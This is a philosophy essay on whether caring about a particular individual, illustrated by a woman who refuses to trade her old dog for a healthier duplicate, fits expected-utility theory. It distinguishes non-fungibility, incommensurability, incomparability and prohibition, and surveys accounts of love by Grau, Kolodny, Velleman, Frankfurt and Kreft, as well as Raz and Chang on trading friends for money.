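# Caring about particular individuals and expected utility: fungibility, trade-offs and price

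## What fungible, commensurable and replaceable mean

People who care about a child, a friend or an old dog care about that particular individual, and an equally good substitute does not make up for the loss. Philosophers of love have tried to explain this attachment, and philosophers of value have asked whether some goods cannot be measured or compared at all. Economists and decision theorists describe an agent by a ranking of outcomes and gambles over outcomes, in which a gain in one place can offset a loss in another. It is not obvious that such a ranking can describe someone attached to one individual.

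Take Ana, whose dog Rex is old and stiff in the hips. A breeder offers her a duplicate with the same coat, the same temper and the same habit of sleeping across the doorway, only younger and in better health. He wants Rex in exchange, and he adds cash on top. Ana refuses. She might mean at least four different things by it:

- Non-fungibility: Rex is not fungible. A thing is fungible when an equally good substitute can replace it without any loss that matters to the agent, and Ana would have lost something even with the duplicate asleep in the doorway.
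- No common scale: Rex and the cash are not commensurable. No single scale measures both his value and the value of money.
- No ranking: the two options are not comparable. Keeping Rex is neither better than taking the offer, nor worse, nor equally good.
- Prohibition: Ana must not make the trade, wherever it stands in her ranking.

Ordinary phrases such as "he's priceless" blur the four. The word "incommensurable" adds to the confusion because philosophers have attached six distinct ideas to it, by Ruth Chang's count in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (2013). The notion goes back to the Pythagoreans, who found that no ratio of whole numbers gives the diagonal of a square in terms of its side. Chang points out that both lengths have a place on the scale of real numbers, so this first famous case of things without a common measure was not really one. She uses "incommensurable" for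 values that no common unit measures, and "incomparable" for things that no ranking relates. Others, including Joseph Raz, call two things "incommensurable" when neither is better and they are not equally good, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* follows that usage. Chang's usage suits Ana's case better because it gives her separate words for two things she might mean.

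### How the four claims come apart

Two banknotes of the same denomination are fungible. Bennett Helm, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Love* (2005), gives the example of exchanging two $5 bills for a $10 bill, after which neither party has lost anything. But fungibility depends on the agent. A shopkeeper who has framed the first note she ever took will not swap it for a crisp one, even though her bank would treat the two as interchangeable.

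Fungibility also doesn't imply a lack of real concern. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt (2000), in *Some Mysteries of Love*, describes a person who wants to help the poor for their own sakes but doesn't mind which poor people he helps. Unlike Ana, he cares about a kind rather than a particular. A particular is one individual person, animal or thing, as opposed to a kind or a set of qualities.

Suppose a museum owns a great painting and its curators judge another, in private hands, to be exactly as good. A fire destroys the first, and the collector gives the museum the second. By the curators' own judgement, the collection is as valuable as before. They may still mourn the burnt painting, because the gift has not brought it back. Two things can therefore be equal in value without being interchangeable, since a gain can balance a loss without undoing it. The paintings might even be valued on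 a single scale, for example if an insurer had valued both at the same sum and the curators thought it fair. In the same way, Ana could deny that Rex is fungible and still agree that he, the duplicate and the cash can all be valued on one scale.

Some philosophers would resist that last step. *Value Pluralism* (2006), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out Michael Stocker and Bernard Williams's argument that a person can choose rightly and still reasonably regret the option she rejected. That regret would be strange if the options differed only in how much of a single good they contained. On this reasoning, Ana's sense of loss would be evidence that Rex and his replacement have no common measure. But the argument works only if the scale measures one ingredient that makes both things good. A scale can also record how two different goods compare. Two walking sticks may both be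 a yard long, and a man may still want back the one his father carved. Chang reports a further reply, that even a single good such as pleasure takes different forms. The rush of good news is unlike a long afternoon on the beach, and someone enjoying one can miss the other.

Things can be ranked without a common scale, such as a thermometer's or a yardstick's, that measures how far apart they are. Chang notes that people can put things in order of importance without any unit for the gaps between them. Oatmeal may be clearly better than cereal for breakfast even if nobody can say how much better. Likewise, Ana may be certain that she would rather keep Rex but be unable to tell the breeder whether he is worth twice the offer or ten times. There are also intermediate cases. Derek Parfit thought that we can compare two poets more precisely than a poet and a historian, so that some comparisons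 have a rough unit.

Assigning a sum of money to something does not prove that its value can be measured on the same scale as money. Aristotle denied that money measures all value, but on Chang's reading he hinted that a stipulated currency might be good enough for practical purposes. If a court ordered a careless driver to compensate Ana for the death of her dog, Rex, the judge would have to set a figure, and Ana could accept the money without believing that it measured Rex's value.

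Philosophers often use careers as an example of options with no ranking at all. Raz imagined someone who could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they don't seem equally good either. If they were equal, any small improvement to the legal career, such as a slightly higher salary, would make it the better one, and it doesn't appear to. Some philosophers reply that one career is better, or the two are equal, and the chooser doesn't know which. John Broome and others think it is indeterminate which of the three relations (better, worse or equal) holds, much as it can be indeterminate whether a man is bald. Chang proposes a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par".

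Whoever is right about the careers, Ana does not behave much like Raz's chooser. A little more cash would not move her, just as a little more salary does not settle the choice between law and music. But if Rex and the offer were incomparable, neither would rank above the other, so Ana would have no more reason to refuse than to accept, and we would expect her to hesitate. She refuses at once, which looks more like the behaviour of someone who ranks keeping Rex higher, though someone who thought the trade forbidden and never ranked the options would also refuse at once.

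A comparison must also be made in some respect, which Chang calls a covering consideration. The duplicate is better than Rex with respect to health, and has longer to live. When Ana ranks the options, or finds that she cannot, the covering consideration is everything that matters to her in the choice.

A prohibition can hold even when none of the other three claims does. Suppose Ana has promised to sell her bicycle to a neighbour for $100, and a stranger then offers $150. The banknotes are fungible, both sums lie on one scale, and the larger ranks above the smaller, but she still must not sell to the stranger. The lack of a ranking also does not by itself make a choice wrong. Raz's chooser, for example, would do no wrong by taking up the law.

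A prohibition differs from the belief that no sum would be enough, though the two are easily confused. Someone with that belief ranks Rex above every amount of money. Philosophers describe this as one value trumping another. Chang's example is that no amount of chocolate-eating could equal the use of one's limbs, or even of a little finger. Someone who accepts a prohibition need not rank Rex this way, and may refuse an offer she thinks is splendid.

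The claims are related, though. If Ana cannot rank Rex against the cash, then no common scale measures the two, because their positions on it would rank them. Chang argues that if no common scale measures them, neither can replace the other without loss. The breakfast and the paintings show that neither implication holds in reverse.

Kant's distinction between price and dignity shows how easily the claims are combined. In David Velleman's version, which Helm summarises, people can exchange things with a price for others of the same value without loss. Comparing the value of things with dignity is meaningless, and replacing one always involves a loss. The word "dignity" therefore covers both non-fungibility and the lack of a ranking. Chang uses the same distinction to make a weaker point, that only things with a price can be measured by a unit. Kant ascribed dignity to persons, so Ana would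 have to explain which part of the idea she wanted to apply to a dog.

### Wanting, preferring and caring

To prefer one thing to another is to rank it higher. A preference can be slight. A traveller may prefer the window seat and forget about it once the train has left. Wanting is a pull towards something, and it can be just as slight. Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, gives the example of an idle wish to flick away a crumb. We want to do it and are willing to be moved by the wish, but we don't care about it at all. He distinguishes this from giving the crumb a low priority, since it wouldn't matter to us if the wish vanished. When we care about something, we want to go on wanting it. We see neglecting the desire as a lapse, and we try to revive it when it fades.

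Helm, in the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on love, instead explains caring in terms of emotions. A gardener fears an approaching hailstorm and is relieved when it passes. She is angry at the rabbits that killed her spinach, and her tomatoes delight her. The storm, rabbits and tomatoes are the targets of these emotions, but the emotions all make sense because of her vegetable garden, which Helm calls their focus. On his account, caring about the garden consists of having, now and in the future, a pattern of emotions with that focus. Similarly, Rex is the focus when Ana worries about his hips, cheers up when the vet is pleased with him, and is short with the neighbour who feeds him chocolate.

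Frankfurt holds that caring is a matter of the will, which strong feelings often accompany but which doesn't require them, while Helm holds that caring is made up of emotions. We don't need to settle this to discuss Ana's case, because on both accounts caring lasts and involves more than choosing one option over another. For the comparison with decision theory, caring means a lasting concern for something for its own sake, which a person shows in emotion, attention and deliberation as well as in choice.

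### Outcomes, lotteries and expected utility

Decision theorists begin from choice. An outcome, in their vocabulary, is a complete description of how things turn out, as far as it matters to the agent. "Ana has a healthy dog and some cash" is too thin a description if it matters to her which dog it is. A lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each, and the word covers any risky option, from a bet on a horse to a walk under a grey sky. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of these numbers, weighted by the probabilities:

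EU = sum of p(i) × u(i)

Here p(i) is the probability of outcome i, u(i) is its utility, and the sum runs over all the outcomes in the lottery. The function represents the agent if she ranks one lottery above another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. Such a function exists only if the agent's preferences meet certain consistency conditions.

Suppose Ana's brother Ben is deciding whether to carry an umbrella, and the chance of rain is 30 percent. For him, staying dry without carrying it has a utility of 10, getting soaked has a utility of 0, and carrying it, a mild nuisance, has a utility of 8 in any weather. Leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, and taking it gives him 8 for certain, so he takes it. If the chance of rain were 10 percent, leaving it would have an expected utility of 9, and he would leave it at home.

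The 8 represents Ben's preferences, not an amount of comfort. It means that he would be indifferent between carrying the umbrella and going without it if the chance of rain were 20 percent, since 0.8 × 10 = 8. Doubling all the numbers and adding five would keep the options in the same order, at 21 against 19, just as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit keeps temperatures in the same order. The zero and the unit are arbitrary on such scales, so a utility of 10 is not "twice as good" as a utility of 5, just as 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10.

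An expected-utility maximizer is an agent who chooses as if to maximize the expected value of some utility function. Ben can do this without calculating expected values, and he probably just looks out of the window. A maximizer also doesn't have to be selfish. If Ana cares whether Rex is comfortable, his comfort is part of the outcome.

It is not yet clear how much Ana would commit herself to by assigning a number to every outcome. Keeping Rex would have a number and so would taking the offer, which might seem to concede that he is commensurable with money and open to trade. But Ben's 8 was only a record of which risks he would take to avoid carrying an umbrella. We still need to ask which of the four claims a utility function can express, and whether expressing one is the same as describing Ana's care for Rex.

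## How love and care settle on one individual

Ana loves Rex's patience with children, the way he leans on people's legs when they stand still, and his lasting dislike of the vacuum cleaner. Philosophers who hold the property view think that our reasons for loving someone are that individual's qualities. Díez and Iacona (2021), in *Love, Reasons, and Replaceability*, defend a relaxed version of this view for romantic love. On their version, the qualities don't have to be virtues, so sex appeal or a gift for music can count as much as honesty, and which qualities count depends on the lover's tastes. The view explains why we love some people and not others, and how love can go wrong. In one of Berit Brogaard's examples, a wife loves her husband because she thinks he is generous and hard-working, but he is slowly poisoning her with arsenic to inherit her money.

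The difficulties, including the duplicate problem, arise because two individuals can share a quality. If Rex's patience and good humour are Ana's reasons for loving him, they are also reasons to love any dog that has them, including the breeder's duplicate. Ana should therefore love the duplicate as much as she loves Rex, and if she could keep only one of them, she shouldn't mind which.

Qualities also come in degrees, which leads to the problem of trading up. Saunders and Stern (2023), in *The Individual as an Object of Love*, quote Troy Jollimore's version, in which Alighieri loves Beatrice for her valuable properties and then meets Carmen, who has all of them and a few more. Reason seems to require him to leave Beatrice for Carmen, but only if he can't love both. Naar (2021), in *The possibility of fitting love*, cites two explanations from Niko Kolodny of why he might not be able to.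 Some kinds of love may be exclusive by nature, or Alighieri may not have the emotional resources to love two people.

Finally, qualities fade. Rex is slower and grumpier than he was, and if Ana's reasons for loving him have weakened, her love should have too. Wong's *A Temporal Relationship Theory for the Justification of Love* uses the usual term, constancy, for love's survival of such changes. Most of us expect some constancy from people who love us, though perhaps not unlimited constancy. Neil Delaney noticed that we want our lovers to keep loving us if we turn into schmucks, but also want them to be people who would never love a schmuck.

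Some defenders of the property view reply that qualities permit love without requiring it. Alighieri may love Carmen, but he isn't irrational if he stays with Beatrice. Saunders and Stern answer that he would still have a reason to love Carmen, and a stronger one. The permission itself is also odd, because if Alighieri left Beatrice as soon as he met someone with better qualities, most people would doubt that he had ever loved her. According to Bennett Helm's article on love in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Neera Badhwar concedes that the people we love are fungible, although we experience them as irreplaceable and are very unlikely to meet a true substitute. That rarity doesn't help Ana much, because her breeder already has a substitute available.

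### The grounds of love and its object

Ingmar Persson also accepts that the beloved is replaceable. He argues that something must cause our love to attach to one person rather than another, and that a thing has the effects it does because of certain features. He concludes that when we love somebody, we love the presence of those features in her. Grau (2010), in *Love and History*, thinks that this confuses the grounds of love with its object. He compares love to the word "water". People may have first picked out water by how it looked and behaved, but the word came to refer to the substance itself, H2O. Similarly, Ana may have picked Rex out of the litter for his one white ear, but she now loves Rex himself.

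This doesn't commit her to believing in a featureless Rex underneath his qualities. Grau borrows a remark by the philosopher Saul Kripke about a table that is brown, wooden and in the room. The table has these properties, but it is neither a bundle of properties nor a bare something underneath them. Love can also make a quality attractive that wasn't attractive before. Grau mentions a man in an Alain de Botton novel who becomes smitten by the gap between his lover's front teeth, though he presumably had no general interest in such gaps.

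The distinction shows that Ana can love Rex himself and still have reasons that mention his qualities. It doesn't explain why qualities that both dogs have should lead her to love Rex rather than the duplicate. Saunders and Stern also object that unless we know how an individual is related to its properties, we can't understand how a property can be a reason to love the individual, and the property may turn out to be what we love after all. The rival accounts differ mainly in what they add to the distinction.

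### Proper names and shared history

Robert Nozick wrote in 1974 that love, like justice, depends on what actually happened. Someone's characteristics may lead us to love her, but we then love the particular person we met, and our love doesn't transfer to someone who scores higher on those characteristics. Robert Kraut, in "Love De Re" (1986), compared this to the way a proper name belongs to its bearer, and Grau defends the comparison.

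Kraut suggested that love for an individual works like a name. Kripke argued that we can use a name successfully with very little correct information about the person, contrary to an older theory that the speaker must have in mind a description that fits that person alone. Suppose all you believe about Chubby Checker is that he wrote "The Twist". He didn't, but when you say so you are still talking about Checker, not the song's real author, because the history of the name leads back to him. The word "stapler", by contrast, applies to anything that fits the description of a stapler. To find out whether someone's love works like a name, we ask whether a substitute with all the same qualities could take the original's place. If it could, the love works more like the word "stapler".

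David Cockburn makes the same point with a joke. A father who doesn't know his son very well might find that another boy fits his description of his son better than his son does. It would be absurd to conclude that the father is worrying about the wrong child when he worries about the boy who lives in his house.

Amélie Rorty thought that the comparison made love too rigid. She argued that people who want someone to love them "for themselves" really want the love to last, and that love ought to change as the lovers change each other. She wrote that a man would be a lunatic to love a woman at 60 exactly as he had loved her at 20. Grau replies that Kraut never asked for this and said explicitly that every love has its limits. A love can be for one particular person without lasting through everything or staying the same. Grau adds that a man in love who has a month to live may accept that the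 affair will be short and still care whether his lover loves him or only his skill at croquet. Someone who loves a set of qualities has more reason to want the beloved never to change than someone who loves a particular person, because any change could remove what he loves.

A more serious objection is that the past may not be a reason for love. Helm doubts that merely having loved someone justifies still loving her once she has begun to lose the qualities that first justified it. Díez and Iacona suspect that shared history is only another quality. For example, Alf painted his house with Betty and not with a replica of her. But if having painted a house with Alf is a reason for him to love Betty, it should also be a reason for him to love any other woman who has done so, and it doesn't appear to be.

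Grau argues that our attachment to individuals needs no deeper justification, rather than looking for a better historical quality to justify it. He borrows Kenneth Henley's comparison with people's concern for themselves. A man can't say anything informative about why it matters to him that he goes on living, and not just that someone like him does, but that doesn't make him irrational. Mark Johnston similarly argues that people who ask for a justification usually want to hear how the attachment makes the world go better, but that nothing further justifies wanting the world to go better either. On this view the attachment is neither rational nor irrational, and it gives us reasons for other things, such as sitting up with a sick friend.

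This seems a good answer to anyone who accuses Ana of a mistake, but it is less satisfying as an explanation. Grau says that some facts help to make sense of loving individuals, for instance that people have experiences, that they are responsible for what they do, and that lovers share a life. He denies that these facts fully justify such love, and he notes that people also treat some artefacts and works of nature as irreplaceable, though these have no experiences.

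### Williams and Parfit on loving a replica

In "Are Persons Bodies?" (1970), Bernard Williams imagined many copies of a woman called Mary Smith, alike in character and apparent memories, and a man who loved Mary Smith the type rather than any one of the women. Williams compared this to loving a work that many companies can perform. An opera lover who can't get to a good *Figaro* would rather hear a poor provincial one than none, and the man would likewise visit whichever run-down Mary Smith lived nearby. Williams expected much of what we call loving a person to break down under these conditions, and he took this as a reason not to underestimate how much our love depends on bodies.

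Derek Parfit agreed that ordinary love doesn't transfer so easily from one person to another. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he described love as a process in which two people build up a shared history, and he accepted that after months or years an identical twin couldn't replace Mary Smith, the woman he imagines loving. But he thought that her Replica could. Mary Smith uses a machine to make the Replica, which has an exactly similar body and seems to remember the whole relationship from the inside. Parfit claimed that he would and should love the Replica, and that only bad reasons could stop him. He didn't mean "should" in a moral sense, but thought it followed from the best conception of the best kind of love. As Grau points out, the passage concerns an imaginary world in which such copying is common. But Parfit's general view was that psychological continuity matters whatever its cause,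 which commits him to the same answer for our world.

Grau replies that Parfit values the past only for what it has left behind. Memories, private jokes and habits of getting along are useful for the future, and the Replica has them. Grau finds a similar view in Hugh LaFollette's work on personal relationships. LaFollette says that Jane wouldn't drop her friend Sarah for Ruth, who has the same traits, because Jane has shared experiences with Sarah but not with Ruth. But an exact replica of Sarah would have something equally useful. Grau thinks Jane could reasonably refuse the replica as well, because Sarah was the one who shared those experiences with her.

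We cannot yet tell from Ana's refusal which of them is right. The breeder's duplicate has never met her, so she could turn it down on Parfit's grounds. A better test would be a dog that greeted her as Rex does and seemed to remember ten years of walks. If Ana would still want Rex, she cares about their past itself and not only about the traces it left in the dog, as Kraut and Grau think people do. Parfit can accept that most people would want the original. He thinks we give this preference more weight than it deserves, so showing that people have it would not refute him.

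Another of Parfit's cases, in which a person divides in two as an amoeba does, is awkward for anyone who appeals to history. Both resulting people have the same past and origin, so a lover who looks to history has no way to choose between them. Grau acknowledges that this case bears less clearly on his concerns than the replica case does.

### The relationship as the reason

Kolodny, in "Love as Valuing a Relationship" (2003), is more specific about how the past matters. He argues that our reason for loving a person is that we have a valuable relationship with her, such as a friendship, a marriage or a family tie. This addresses all three difficulties. Alighieri has no relationship with Carmen, however charming she is, and none with a duplicate of Beatrice. His relationship with Beatrice can also continue when her qualities fade.

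The usual objection to Kolodny's account is that it makes the relationship, rather than the person, the object of love. Saunders and Stern remark that if you love your son only because he is your son, it isn't clear that you love him. They also find it odd that a man might like nothing about his wife and love her for the sake of their thirty years together. Kolodny replies that the relationship is the ground of love, or the reason for it, while the other person is its object, which he calls the "focus". Saunders and Stern think he still needs to explain what it is to love the individual, as opposed to her properties.

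Bereavement raises a related problem. Parents who lose a child may later have another and form just as good a relationship with the second child. They still grieve for the first, and nobody would tell them that they had made up the loss. Kolodny could say that they valued their relationship with the first child in particular, and not just as one of its kind. But then the relationship is itself a particular that no equally good one can replace, and we still need to explain why.

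Other cases suggest that love doesn't always need a good relationship, or any relationship. Díez and Iacona follow Sara Protasi in thinking that there can be reasons for unrequited love, even when the lover has no chance of a relationship. Naar considers a man who loves his brother although they get on badly. If only valuable relationships justify love, the man's love is unjustified, which sounds harsh. But if any relationship can justify love, it is hard to see why a miserable one would be a reason to love anybody.

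### Dignity and bestowed value

David Velleman tries to explain how love settles on one individual by the kind of value that a person has. He relies on Kant's distinction between price and dignity. In the passage behind it, which Brewer (2018) quotes in *Acknowledging Others*, Kant says that whatever is "above all price" has no equivalent. On Kant's view, a human being considered merely as a clever animal has only a price, and we have dignity as beings capable of morality. Velleman holds that respect and love are both responses to dignity. Respect keeps us from using a person as a mere means to our ends, and love lowers our emotional defences against that person.

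If Velleman is right, a duplicate of Beatrice would not be equivalent to her, because nothing is. But everyone has dignity, so we need to know why Alighieri loves her in particular. Velleman says that only some people's ways of showing their dignity in what they do happen to get past our defences. This gives a cause of the love but not a reason for it. Helm also finds the explanation circular. It makes sense for me to be disappointed when you lose a race, and not when a stranger does, because I love you. Velleman can't say this, since on his account openness to such feelings turns respect into love.

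Kantians argue that the capacity for rational choice has unconditional value. Brewer replies that this doesn't make people irreplaceable, because something with unconditional value can still be traded for something else. Some utilitarians, for example, think that every pleasure is unconditionally valuable, and they see no contradiction in giving up a small pleasure for a bigger one. Brewer agrees with Kant that human beings are irreplaceable, but he doesn't think that respect for rational agents can reveal this, and suggests that love does.

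Ana also has reason to look beyond Velleman's account, because he takes love to be a response to persons as such. On his view, someone who claims to love her dog is confused. He could allow that Ana has some other deep attachment to Rex, but we would then still need a separate account of why she turns the breeder down.

Harry Frankfurt holds that children are so valuable to their parents because their parents love them, and that this love isn't a response to value the parents had already noticed. On his view, love has causes but doesn't need reasons, so the problem about duplicates doesn't arise. If Rex's qualities were never Ana's reason for loving him, the fact that another dog has them gives her no reason to love that dog. Frankfurt writes that a lover's concern is for one individual "in its sheer particularity", and that no substitute could be equivalent. He also thinks there are things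 a lover can't bring himself to do, which is relevant to refusals like Ana's.

We can value others for their own sake without caring about any particular individual. Frankfurt's own example is a person who wants to help the poor, whoever they are. He therefore has to add that love fixes on a particular individual, but this describes the attachment more than it explains it. Saunders and Stern also think it too extreme to say that love has no reasons at all. When we say that we love Corrina partly for her sense of humour, we seem to be giving a reason, even if a modest one.

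### Two recent proposals

Naar tries to give both qualities and relationships a place in our reasons for love. He compares love to fear. Cliffs are dangerous and so worth fearing, but you have a reason to feel afraid only when you are near one. Similarly, many people are lovable, but you have no reason to love them if you have never had anything to do with them. Your reasons for loving a friend are the good qualities she has shown in your relationship. The relationship matters because it gives you an understanding of her that a list of her merits could not, but it doesn't make her lovable, since she already was before you met.

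This deals well with the case of Carmen. Alighieri may hear many good things about her, but he doesn't yet understand her goodness as he understands Beatrice's, and a friendship they might have later can't give him that understanding now. A perfect replica of Beatrice is a harder case. Naar grants that some feeling for the replica would be appropriate, though not love of the same depth, and that loyalty to the original might count against even that feeling. One could still ask what Alighieri fails to understand about a woman who is just like Beatrice in every respect he has come to appreciate.

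Díez and Iacona make a version of this argument by distinguishing two senses of having a reason. If Alf has good evidence that the supermarket is open, he has a reason to go there, even if it unexpectedly closed a minute ago. In another sense he has no reason to go, because it is shut. They grant that Romeo's acquaintance with Juliet may give him a reason in the first sense to treat her as irreplaceable. But they argue that the facts that make Juliet right for Romeo are equally true of a perfect replica, so in the second sense he has the same reasons to love the replica. They admit that they have no argument against someone who thinks love is unique in this respect.

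Even if Díez and Iacona are right, Juliet may not be fungible. Romeo might have excellent reasons to love the replica and still lose something if it took Juliet's place, just as parents have every reason to love a second child but would still lose something if that child replaced the first. They also separate whether a man has reasons to love someone new from what he owes his present partner.

Kreft addresses this loss directly, in an account that Saunders and Stern mention as an attempt to solve the problem by way of desire. Kreft imagines an offer to exchange a small child, Ada, for another, Eva, who has all of Ada's good qualities and sleeps better. Ada will be happy in her new family. If her parents agreed in a moment of confusion, they would be horrified when they came to their senses. They would also feel guilty towards Ada, although nobody had harmed her. Frankfurt can explain the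 horror, since the parents have gone against what they care about most. He has more trouble explaining the guilt, because they seem to have wronged Ada and not only themselves.

Kreft explains the guilt as Velleman does, by saying that Ada is a person and no person is replaceable. To explain the grief, Kreft adds that love is a desire for an open-ended "deep conversation" with someone about how each of you sees the world. The conversation doesn't need words, and can include throwing a baby in the air or looking at a beetle together. A neighbour who respects Ada can see that she is irreplaceable, but only those who want this conversation with her will feel the loss as an injury to themselves.

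Kreft's account combines the advantages of two views, but like Velleman's, it relies on the claim that persons are irreplaceable. If Brewer is right that Kant's argument doesn't establish this claim, Kreft needs some other ground for it. The account is also demanding, since it implies that a woman who is fond of her cranky grandfather and looks after him doesn't love him if she has no wish to know what he thinks about anything that matters. Kreft says that we sometimes experience animals as persons, so the account may cover Rex, though it is hard to describe Ana's walks with him as an exchange of perspectives.

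### Attachment to things

People can be attached to one particular object, even though it has no dignity and no perspective on the world. Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom studied this in *Children Prefer Certain Individuals over Perfect Duplicates* (2008). They showed children aged three to six a "copying machine" made of two boxes. An experimenter put an object into one box and an identical object appeared in the other, a conjuring trick that the children took for real copying. Some children had brought a blanket or soft toy they were strongly attached to, and others had brought a toy that was merely a favourite. The children with attachment objects were less willing than the others to choose the copy over the original. Most of them wanted the original back, and some wouldn't let the machine copy it at all.

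The children also owned and liked their favourite toys, so ownership and liking don't explain the whole difference. In a second study, Hood and Bloom told children that an object had belonged to Queen Elizabeth II. The children often valued it more than its copy, but showed no such bias for another kind of valuable object. So an object's history can matter even to a child who has no attachment to it.

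The samples were small, and researchers can't randomly assign children a beloved blanket, so children who have one may differ from other children in other ways. The researchers also couldn't duplicate a worn blanket. A child who refused the copy may have worried that it would smell wrong, which is a concern about its qualities rather than about which blanket it was. Still, the results count against the idea that only philosophers, or only adults with a theory of personal identity, care which of two identical things they have.

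G. A. Cohen thought this sort of concern was often right. In *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), he described an eraser he had used for most of his working life. It started as a cube and was now a dingy, roundish lump. He would have hated to lose it, even if someone had offered him another of exactly the same shape and colour. Cohen called the eraser's value to him personal value, because it depended on the eraser's connection with him. He thought there was also a reason to preserve things that are valuable in their own right, whoever they belong to.

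Suppose an architect offers to replace a town's fine old library with a slightly better one. Someone who wants there to be as much value as possible should accept, but Cohen would keep the old library. He thought that the maximizer treats valuable things as mere containers for value, and so doesn't mind losing one if its replacement holds more. Cohen thought we should instead value the things themselves, which gives us a reason to keep those that exist. That reason doesn't apply to the new library, because it hasn't been built. If the town already had the better building, Cohen would keep that one instead.

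Cohen defended this as a bias, not an absolute rule. Suppose, for illustration, that the old library is worth 100 on a scale the town accepts, and the bias in its favour adds another 20. The town should then turn down a replacement worth 105, although it is better, but may accept one worth 150. People could reasonably miss the old building afterwards.

Ana's attachment to Rex could be like this. She would refuse the breeder's duplicate, even though it has younger hips. But she might give Rex up for a large enough benefit, such as money for an operation her brother needed. Rex would then have a cash price, but he would not be fungible, because nothing would replace what she lost. If Ana would turn down every offer, however large, her attachment to one particular dog does not by itself explain why.

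## Why refusing a trade may be part of caring

Perhaps refusing such offers is part of caring. Joseph Raz argued for something like this in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), using friendship and money as his example. Chang (2001), in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, sets out his argument and rejects most of it. She imagines an eccentric billionaire who offers her a million dollars to end her friendship with Eve. By "money" she means the ordinary things it buys, such as cars, cruises and fine meals, because if she needed the million for an operation to save her mother's life, she would be comparing Eve with her mother.

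### Raz's argument

In Chang's reconstruction, the argument has eight steps:

1. Friends typically refuse to give up a friend for money, and they are indignant at the suggestion that they might.
2. Social conventions make these responses part of friendship. Someone who lacks them has some other kind of relationship.
3. The responses symbolise a high regard for friendship.
4. They can do so only if the person has some belief about how friendship and money compare.
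5. She can't believe that friendship is worth less than money, or the same, since neither belief amounts to a high regard for it.
6. She can't believe that it is worth more either. If she did, she would gladly pay money to get a friend, and she isn't willing to do that.
7. She must therefore believe that friendship and money are incomparable.
8. Since the refusal is part of being a friend, this belief is too.

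Raz concludes that friendship and money are incomparable (he says "incommensurable") for anyone capable of friendship, but not for everyone. On his view, a man who says that money matters more to him than friends is not mistaken and does nothing wrong, but he can't have friends. Raz thinks there is no neutral standpoint from which to ask whether the two are "really" comparable.

People do leave their friends behind for better-paid jobs in distant cities, and nobody is indignant about it. Raz replies that taking cash for not seeing someone symbolises a lack of regard for her. But a job and a friendship are both parts of a life, he says, and people may decide how to balance them, though some balances would still show disloyalty. Chang gives two similar contrasts. Many people wouldn't let someone die for any amount of cash, but would spend only a limited amount to save a sailor trapped in a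 sunken submarine. Most people wouldn't take a lump sum for exposure to a carcinogen, though many accept a higher wage for the same exposure at work.

### Chang's reply

Chang doubts that judging a friendship to be worth more than a dollar could disqualify anyone from being a friend. She imagines someone who has never wondered whether friendship and money are comparable and who now decides, perhaps after reading some philosophy, that they are. We wouldn't conclude that he had never had any friends. We might well conclude this if he said he would trade a friend for a box of Cracker Jacks.

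Incomparability is also the wrong relation for expressing high regard, because it applies equally to both sides. People who think that a limerick can't be compared with elevator music aren't showing special respect for the limerick. Chang suspects that Raz has been misled by another sense of the word, in which we call a pianist's performance "incomparable" and mean that it is far better than the others. The belief that something is incomparable in that sense does express high regard, but it does so by comparing the performance with others.

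The sixth step, about buying friends, is the most ingenious. Raz describes a ranking that would explain both refusals. It puts avoiding a naked exchange of friendship for cash first, having the friend second, and having the money third. Someone with this ranking keeps her friend if she has one and her money if she doesn't. Raz admits that the ranking fits people's choices but denies that it captures what they value. If they thought friendship better than money, he says, they would have to condemn anyone who pursued money instead as acting against reason, and most of us think only that such a life is poorer in some ways and richer in others.

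Chang replies that pursuing money can be a mistake. Someone who has the necessities of life but no friends or luxuries, and has an equal chance of getting either, should pursue friends. She also doubts that people would always refuse to buy a friendship. The idea sounds wrong partly because nobody can buy a ready-made friendship. If God offered a rich and lonely man a history shared with a friend in exchange for a yacht, the man should accept.

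The early steps of Raz's argument survive this fairly well. Chang accepts them for the sake of argument, and her own Cracker Jacks example suggests that some refusals are part of being a friend. A friend needn't refuse every sum, or refuse money that would save a life. But the inference from refusal to incomparability fails, because other beliefs would support the refusal at least as well. Ana may think that Rex is worth vastly more than the cash, or that he isn't the kind of thing one sells. The second belief isn't about relative worth, and Chang points out that Raz never considers beliefs of that kind.

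Chang proposes emphatic comparability in place of incomparability. One good is emphatically better than another if it is better and would stay better however much more of the other we added. If her friendship with Eve is better than a million dollars, and no further dollars would change that, the friendship is emphatically better than the million. She doesn't claim that every friendship outranks every sum. She would rank a million dollars' worth of goods above her distant friendship with her local butcher, with whom she exchanges slightly forced pleasantries. James Griffin described a similar pattern, which he called "discontinuity", in which "enough of A outranks any amount of B" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

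If Ana ranks Rex in this way, he has no cash price, but she has still compared him with money. It is less clear that the ranking explains her indignation. A homeowner who turns down a low bid isn't usually offended, although she may be if the bid is absurd. If Rex is emphatically better than money, every bid for him is absurd. But Ana might also be offended because the breeder took her for someone who would sell, which has more to do with Raz's point about symbols than with how much more she values Rex than money.

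### What a caring person considers

Raz and Chang disagree about what Ana believes when she refuses. Other philosophers look at how she deliberates, and some think that caring keeps certain thoughts or options out of her deliberation.

Elizabeth Anderson, whom Chang also criticises, holds that to value something is to take a favourable attitude towards it, and that these attitudes differ in kind. We love our mothers and our friends in different ways, not just to different degrees. So someone whose mother and friend both need her considers what she owes each in the circumstances, rather than which has the greater overall value. Anderson says such goods have a status rather than a weight, and there is no good reason to weigh them against each other. As a pragmatist, she thinks a comparison with no practical use is neither true nor false, so she concludes that the goods are incomparable.

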